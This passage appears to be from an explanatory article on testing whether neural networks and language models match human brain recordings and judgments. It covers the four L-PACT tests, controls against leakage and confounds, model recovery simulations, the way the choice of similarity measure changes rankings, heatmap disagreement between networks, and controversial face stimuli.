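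1. The model's features must predict held-out responses better than nuisance features, such as word timing, and better than the best of several control versions. The controls include random features and the model's own features shifted in time.
2. The pattern of the model's scores across electrodes or sensors must resemble the pattern found between brain recordings, again more closely than the controls do.
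3. Removing one kind of information, such as surprisal, must harm the prediction of the matching brain responses more than it harms others.
4. The remaining effect must be large enough relative to how well brain recordings agree with each other.

Jia applied the four tests to MEG-MASC, which contains MEG recordings of people listening to stories, and to two sets of recordings from electrodes in or on the brain, Brain Treebank and Podcast ECoG. There were 146 cases, each combining a dataset, a language model and a type of information, among other choices. None of the cases passed any of the tests.

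A result like this could mean that the procedure can't detect anything, so Jia also ran positive controls, for which the right answer is known. A simulated signal passed all four tests. In Brain Treebank, recordings from one run matched those from another run much better than scrambled recordings did. The procedure also detected responses to word onsets and to the loudness of speech. But comparisons between different people in Podcast ECoG did not pass.

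These checks show that the procedure can detect strong signals, but not that it can detect signals as weak as those language models usually produce. The simulated signal had a prediction score of 0.99 in Jia's follow-up, *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (June 2026). No real recording was shown to pass all four tests, even when another brain recording replaced the model.

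The study's scores were also very low before any comparison with controls, with only 35 of 414 prediction results correlating positively with the brain data. In the follow-up, the average correlations per participant were 0.006, 0.000 and 0.003 for the three datasets, none distinguishable from zero. L-PACT therefore provides little evidence about studies in which language models predict brain data well, because the models in this analysis hardly predicted it.

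Coverage was also uneven, with MEG-MASC supplying 134 of the 146 cases but only one run suitable for the second test. Because the cases share participants and models, they amount to far fewer than 146 independent failures. The largest of the six language models had 1.7 billion parameters, which is very small by 2026 standards.

Even a real effect is unlikely to pass under the all-or-nothing rule. A case must pass the four tests, beat the controls and replicate across recordings, which makes six conditions. If a real effect had an 80% chance of meeting each condition independently, it would meet all six only 26% of the time. Beating the best of eight controls is also harder than it sounds, because the best control's score is partly luck, like that of the top model on a heavily used test set.

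Jia acknowledges that the rule is conservative and can hide partial evidence. The rule suits the claim that a model shares the brain's organisation and computations, because that claim should need several kinds of support, but it is too strict for the claim that a model predicts brain responses.

The follow-up tested eight models and included more cases from the two electrode datasets. This time 67 of 432 cases (16%) passed the prediction test, none of them from MEG-MASC. That is not far above the 11% that a model no better than eight equally good controls would reach by chance. Averaged over participants, the models scored below the best control in all three datasets. No cases passed in the first paper, so the result depends on which cases the analysis includes, but neither paper finds a consistent advantage for language models.

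### Five controls, in order

Researchers should check the split between training and test data first, because a leak between them distorts every later comparison. They should choose the other controls before seeing the scores and report each one separately, so that readers can tell which explanation remains.

1. Hold out contiguous blocks, preferably whole stories or sessions, and leave a gap at each boundary. This rules out leaks from neighbouring moments. For photographs, the corresponding check is for overlap between fitting and test images.
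2. Fit nuisance features alone, then together with the network. For language, these should include word rate, position, word length, word frequency and loudness. Only the improvement from adding the network counts as evidence for it. This rules out the listed properties as the full explanation, but not ones that the researchers left out. The two sets of features need separate ridge penalties, because a shared penalty can suppress the smaller set.
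3. Test the same network with random weights, using several random starts. If the trained network does better, its design alone can't explain the score, and neither can the length and position information that an untrained network carries. If the two score the same, training may still matter, since trained image networks can recover more of the response patterns that people share.
4. Replace the network's features with random ones that are equally numerous and vary equally smoothly over time. This rules out the possibility that any large, smooth set of features would have scored as well.
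5. Shift the network's real features along the recording by a few minutes, moving the end to the beginning, and refit. The features keep their number, smoothness and internal structure but no longer match what the person heard. This rules out a score that comes from slow changes in both the features and the recording. If the correctly timed features beat all of 99 different shifts, the p-value is 0.01. The shifts must be longer than the autocorrelation lasts, or the shifted features will still partly match the brain responses.

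## Telling competing models apart

Even after researchers have ruled out leaks and nuisance features, several models may fit the human data about equally well. Höfling and colleagues counted a model as tied with the best one if its average score fell within the best model's 95% confidence interval. In most visual regions, several of the 47 models tied for best. The highest scorers overall included V-JEPA 2, which learned from unlabelled videos, CLIP, which learned from pictures with captions, and a network trained to work out the 3D layout of scenes. The rule probably exaggerates the number of ties, because every score came from the same ten people and comparing models within each person could detect smaller differences.

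Competing models also tied in an earlier study of a brain area involved in recognising objects, *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human Inferior Temporal Cortex Well* (Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues, 2021). Trained networks accounted for 57% more of the explainable variance than untrained ones, and fitting the networks' features to the brain data improved the match by another 124%. The fitting therefore contributed more to the final score than the networks' training did.

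Error bars show whether the gap between two models' scores is larger than chance would produce, but a wrong model can consistently score higher than the right one. Researchers can't measure how often this happens using real data, because nobody knows which model is right.

### Model recovery

Researchers can use a model recovery test to check whether their comparison can tell competing models apart. They simulate human answers from a known model, run their usual comparison on those answers, and count how often the known model wins. If it often loses, a win on real data is weak evidence that the winner is the right model.

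Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, ran this test on 20 vision networks and the THINGS odd-one-out task:

1. They fitted each network to 4.5 million human judgments. A table of weights W turned the network's features X into new features XW. Similarities and choice probabilities then followed from XW as in the THINGS embedding, with dot products and a softmax.
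2. They made each fitted network's choices as variable as people's. Dividing the similarities by a larger number before the softmax makes choices more random. They adjusted this number until the network's most likely answer would be correct 67.8% of the time, the rate at which one person agrees with the majority of others.
3. They picked one fitted network as the truth and drew artificial answers from it for new triplets.
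4. They took all 20 networks in their original form, including the one behind the answers, and fitted each to the artificial answers from scratch.
5. They scored the networks on pictures left out of the fit and noted whether the true one came first.

For each dataset size, they repeated steps 3 to 5 a total of 600 times, using 30 random sets of triplets for each of the 20 networks.

| Triplets used for fitting | How often the true network won |
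|---|---|
| A few thousand | less than 20% |
| 100,000 | less than 50% |
| 4.2 million | less than 80% |

The comparison works better than guessing, which would pick the right network 5% of the time. But even with almost as many judgments as THINGS contains, it led to the wrong network in more than a fifth of cases. With ten more candidate networks, the success rate levelled off at about 70%.

Conclusions about broad types of model were not much more reliable. Avitan and Golan sorted the 30 networks by whether they had learned from labels, from pictures alone or from pictures with text. The top-ranked network was of the same type as the true network only 73.7% of the time. When the networks were sorted by architecture, the types matched 70.3% of the time, even though there were only two. A transformer at the top of such a ranking is therefore weak evidence that people process pictures more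 like transformers than like convolutional networks.

The exact percentages depend on the set of networks, and the simulations cover only one behavioural task. Brain recordings have many channels and a different kind of noise, so recovery could be better or worse with them. Real comparisons are also harder because the true process in people's heads is not among the candidate models, so a good recovery rate is only a minimum requirement.

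### Why a flexible mapping lets the wrong model win

Different features can become equally good. Suppose, for example, that a brain area has two voxels, one that responds to animals and one that responds to large things. Model A has exactly these two features, Model B has their sum and difference, and Model C has the same features as A, but its size feature is five times as strong.

| Picture | Brain and Model A | Model B | Model C |
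|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Elephant | 1, 1 | 2, 0 | 1, 5 |
| Cup | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Lorry | 0, 1 | 1, −1 | 0, 5 |

Although no unit in Model B responds only to animals, half the sum of its two features is 1 for the mouse and the elephant and 0 for the cup and the lorry, the same as the animal voxel's response. Half their difference gives the size voxel's response. For Model C, the regression only has to divide the size feature by five. With enough noise-free data, all three models predict both voxels perfectly, for these pictures and for any new ones.

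When data are limited and noisy, the model that scores best is the one whose weights are easiest to learn. It may not be the one with the right features, especially if the fitting method penalises some weights more than others.

Something similar probably happened in the simulations. Avitan and Golan measured how much fitting to human judgments changed each network's dissimilarity matrix, as 1 minus the correlation between the matrices before and after fitting. The change was 0.17 for a version of CLIP and 0.55 for EfficientNet B7, an image classifier. When the fitted EfficientNet generates the artificial answers, the original EfficientNet has to relearn its large change during the comparison, while CLIP starts much closer to human-like answers. The penalty also favours CLIP, because it pulls W towards leaving the features unchanged. This version of CLIP was the most persistent false winner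 in the simulations, and EfficientNet often lost on data it had generated.

Networks were also harder to recover if their fitted features spread over many dimensions. Effective dimensionality measures this spread:

effective dimensionality = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

Each λ is the variance along one dimension. Four equal variances give 4, while variances of 9 and 1 give only 1.2. After fitting, the value was 16 for CLIP and 218 for EfficientNet. More dimensions probably take more data to learn, though a pattern across 20 networks can't establish the cause.

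Recovery did not improve when Avitan and Golan reduced every network to 500 features, giving each a table of 500 × 500 weights, so unequal numbers of weights were not the main problem.

### Predictive accuracy against identification

A stricter mapping makes models easier to tell apart but lowers their scores. Avitan and Golan compared several degrees of flexibility on the human judgments. These averages and gaps come from their published scores for the 20 networks:

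| What the mapping can do | Average accuracy | Gap between best and worst |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original features) | 43.2% | 16.8 points |
| Strengthen or weaken each feature | 49.4% | 15.9 points |
| Mix features into 30 new ones | 55.7% | 8.2 points |
| Mix features without limit | 55.5% | 8.9 points |

Free mixing raised the average by 12 percentage points and roughly halved the gap between networks. The top two, CLIP and a vision transformer trained on labelled pictures, reached 59.6% and 59.3%. Avitan and Golan repeated the recovery test with each kind of mapping and found the same trade-off, with recovery falling as predictive accuracy rose.

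The best compromise depends on the purpose. The flexible mapping is better for a tool that only has to predict choices, since it then matters little if two networks give nearly the same predictions. Testing which network represents objects as people do requires a mapping under which the right network would usually score highest. Unlimited mixing is hard to justify for either purpose here, because 30 mixtures predicted the choices just as well.

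A recovery test needs computing time but no new participants, so researchers can run it before they pay for any data and change the task or the mapping if recovery is poor. The simulations took about 9.5 minutes each on one graphics processor. At that speed, testing five candidate networks at one dataset size, with 30 repetitions each, would take about a day.

### How the measure changes the ranking

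In the example with the mouse and the lorry, the three models tie under linear prediction but not under other measures. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) here correlates the squared distances between pairs of pictures in the model with those in the brain. Every squared distance in Model B is twice the one in the brain, so the correlation is perfect. In Model C, the mouse is close to the cup and far from the elephant, which lowers the correlation. One-to-one matching pairs each voxel with a single unit of the model and averages the correlations of the pairs. This favours Model C, because rescaling a unit doesn't affect its correlation.

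| Measure | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear prediction | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| RSA | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| One-to-one matching | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 |

RSA thus ranks B above C, and one-to-one matching reverses the order. Neither ranking is a mistake, because RSA doesn't measure how information is divided among units and one-to-one matching doesn't measure how strongly each unit responds.

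Real rankings also shift when features can be mixed. In Avitan and Golan's results, the older image network VGG19 fell from third of 20 with its original features to eleventh with unlimited mixing. A network trained without labels by a method called SimCLR rose from seventeenth to fifth.

The choice of measure can also change conclusions about the brain. Higher visual cortex has a ventral stream for recognising things, a dorsal stream for guiding actions, and a lateral stream for motion and social information. *Sparse components distinguish visual pathways & their alignment to neural networks* (Marvi, Kanwisher and Khosla, 2025) compared standard image networks with all three streams, using data from four participants in the Natural Scenes Dataset. Linear prediction and RSA both indicated a close match with every stream. A measure that depends on how information is divided among units showed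 a clear match with the ventral stream and much weaker matches with the other two.

Their measure breaks the responses into 20 components, such as one for faces and one for food, and checks whether two pictures activate the same component most strongly. The researchers calculate how often this happens for each pair of pictures, as a fraction of 50 runs, and correlate these fractions between brain and network. In simulations, mixing the features, as in Model B, lowered this score but left RSA almost unchanged.

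Marvi and colleagues argue that the division of information matters biologically because a neuron receives input from only a small part of the previous area. If so, a network can contain the information that the dorsal stream uses without organising it so that the next brain area could read it. The result still needs testing on other recordings because the team designed the measure to investigate this discrepancy.

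A similarity measure can be too strict or too flexible. Matching single units can make two systems look different when they contain the same features in different arrangements. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) examines this problem in neural networks. When Thobani and colleagues compared network layers, a unit-matching method rated layers 2 and 3 as less alike than layers 2 and 4, although 2 and 3 are neighbours. A very flexible mapping, itself a seven-layer network, made different layers harder to tell apart. A more constrained mapping predicted matching layers about as well and separated different layers better.

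Researchers should therefore choose the measure that fits the claim before seeing the scores, then report whether the ranking holds under a measure that ignores different things. Two measures with different names may not provide this check. The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* points out that RSA and centred kernel alignment, another popular measure, are mathematically equivalent once RSA includes a step that subtracts the mean.

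### Similar predictions, different explanations

Researchers sometimes use a successful model to explain what people pay attention to. They make a heatmap of the parts of a picture that most affect the model's prediction, and treat it as a guide to the cues people use. This is risky if equally successful models give different heatmaps.

Re Depaolini and Hasson tested this with the six networks they had trained to predict how authentic AI-generated images look to people. The two best, DenseNet161 and Barlow Twins, predicted the ratings almost equally well. The team made heatmaps in three ways:

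- Grad-CAM uses the network's internal activations and how sensitive the prediction is to them.
- LIME hides random combinations of image segments and fits a simple model of how each segment changes the prediction.
- Pixel masking covers small squares one at a time and records how the prediction changes.

Heatmaps from ten training runs of the same network were similar, with average correlations of 0.78 to 0.99 for Grad-CAM and 0.76 to 0.88 for LIME. Agreement between different networks was at best moderate for Grad-CAM, low for LIME and close to zero for pixel masking, except between the two closely related VGG networks. A researcher's explanation of why an image looks fake would therefore depend heavily on the choice of network.

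The LIME result is the most convincing, because its heatmaps were stable within each network but differed between networks. For pixel masking, the team did not measure stability within networks, so unreliable heatmaps could explain some of the disagreement between networks. The comparison also somewhat favours agreement within a network, because training runs of the same network differed only in a small module on top.

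Some networks also predicted the ratings for the wrong reason. Images that people found authentic also tended to look technically good, and the two kinds of rating correlated at 0.84. Re Depaolini and Hasson removed the part of each authenticity rating and prediction that image quality could account for, and correlated what was left:

| Network | Correlation with authenticity | After removing quality |
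|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 0.63 | 0.16 |
| Barlow Twins | 0.62 | 0.24 |
| VGG19 | 0.56 | 0.03 |
| VGG16 | 0.54 | 0.01 |
| EfficientNetB3 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

The VGG networks had higher raw scores than EfficientNetB3 but captured almost nothing specific to authenticity. Even the higher scores that remained after controlling for quality ratings may be overestimates, because the ratings are noisy and controlling for them does not remove all of quality's influence.

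Averaging the predictions of 60 trained versions, ten of each network, raised the correlation with the ratings to 0.73, but this doesn't show which network's heatmap, if any, matches the cues that people use.

### Stimuli that make models disagree

If two models predict the same answer to a stimulus, showing it to people can't reveal which model is better. This may be true of most randomly chosen stimuli. Researchers can learn more from each participant by choosing "controversial" stimuli, for which the models predict different answers.

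Guo and colleagues used the face experiment described earlier, in which 864 people ordered pairs of faces by dissimilarity, to compare six networks with the same architecture but different training. Some had learned to identify people, others to reconstruct images, classify objects, or work out the 3D shape, texture and lighting behind a picture. The researchers did not fit any weights to the human answers, so a flexible mapping could not hide differences between the networks. They only chose each network's best layer, using other participants' data.

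To make the stimuli, the team started with random artificial faces and treated each network in turn as the truth. For a given set of faces, it calculated:

margin = (match with a second copy of the true network) − (match with its best rival)

The second copy of the true network had the same training but a different random start. Suppose this copy matches the true network at 0.95 and the best rival matches it at 0.90. The margin is only 0.05, so noise in people's answers could easily hide it. An algorithm then adjusts the faces step by step to increase the margins. If the matches become 0.90 and 0.40, the margin grows to 0.50. The algorithm gives the most weight to cases where a rival still beats the true network, and it includes limits that keep the faces looking like faces.

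For each type of face, 144 people judged random pairs and another 144 judged controversial ones. With random pairs of faces seen from the front, none of the 15 comparisons between networks was significant. With controversial pairs, at least eight were, because two networks trained on artificial faces did significantly worse than each of the other four.

When the faces also varied in pose, the gap between the 3D network and a reconstruction network was 0.07 with random pairs and 0.31 with controversial ones (on a transformed correlation scale), with test statistics of 2.60 and 11.70. Such a statistic grows with the square root of the amount of data, so random pairs would need about (11.70 / 2.60)² ≈ 20 times as much data to give equally strong evidence, or about 2,900 people instead of 144. This is a rough figure for one comparison that the paper gives as an example, so the typical saving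 may be smaller.

Controversial stimuli separate the models they were designed to compare, and a new candidate may require new stimuli. Scores on them are also weak evidence of how well a model predicts judgments of ordinary faces, which is why Guo and colleagues tested random pairs too. Within each type of face, the networks ranked in broadly the same order on controversial and random pairs, so the optimisation mostly enlarged existing differences.

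The type of face mattered more. The 3D network was among the best on artificial faces, but a network trained to identify people from photographs did best on photorealistic ones. Across all conditions, these two and the object classifier were statistically tied, and all six networks remained below the noise ceiling. The best-matching layer also changed with the type of face, which is evidence that no single layer corresponds to how people represent faces.
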